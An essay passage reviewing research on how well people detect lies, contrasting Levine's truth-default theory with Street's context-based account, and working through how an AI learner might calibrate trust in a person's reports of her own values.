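People are poor at recognizing lies as they hear them. Bond and DePaulo's *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006) combined results from 206 documents, covering 24,483 judges with no special training or equipment. The judges were right 54 percent of the time, correctly identifying 47 percent of lies and 61 percent of true statements.

A designer who hired such people to label lies about values would gain very little. If 10 percent of statements are lies, a statement that an average judge calls a lie has only a 12 percent chance of being one. The judge would be right about 60 percent of the time overall, while someone who believed every statement would be right 90 percent of the time.

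Timothy Levine's truth-default theory explains why people might rely on belief in this way. Levine writes in IAI's *When to believe lies* that people are typically honest unless they have a specific reason to deceive, and that they tend to believe others unless something triggers doubt. Checking every statement would be an impossible burden. The theory also suggests that laboratory studies make trust look worse than it is, because usually about half the statements in them are lies. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reexamines Bond and DePaulo's data with that problem in mind.

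Critics accept that people tend to believe what they hear but doubt that belief is a default. Chris Street argues that listeners make informed guesses, relying on what they know about the situation because a speaker's manner usually reveals little. Street and Kingstone apply this to experiments in which distracted people believe more of what they hear. They suggest that these people are undecided and rely on context when the experimenter forces them to answer.

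The two theories differ mainly in how much a learner should trust a speaker before it has a specific reason for doubt. Under Levine's theory, the learner could do as people do and believe Dana until it notices a motive to lie. Under Street's, it would start with a different level of trust in each setting, so it might doubt what she tells her adviser before she has said anything suspicious. Street's approach fits the calculations above more naturally, but the learner needs to know how often people misreport their values in each setting.

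Diary studies of everyday lies counted lies per day and per interaction, but not how many true statements people made about their values, so we can't tell from them what share of value reports are false. How often people lie also varies greatly with the situation. Serota and colleagues cite an estimate that applicants tell outright lies in between 28 and 75 percent of job interviews. When Dana wants her adviser's approval, their conversation may be more like an interview than ordinary talk, but she has little reason to lie to an assistant about which seat she wants.

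The diaries also leave out anyone who is sincerely wrong about herself. Suppose Dana can prefer only saving or spending, is sincere 90 percent of the time, and is right about her own preference 90 percent of the time. When she is insincere, she says the opposite of what she believes, which is occasionally true, as in what Icard and colleagues call an erroneous lie. If the two kinds of error are independent, her reports are true with probability

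0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

A perfect lie detector would raise this only to 0.9, because it would reveal what she believes her values are but wouldn't correct her mistakes about them.
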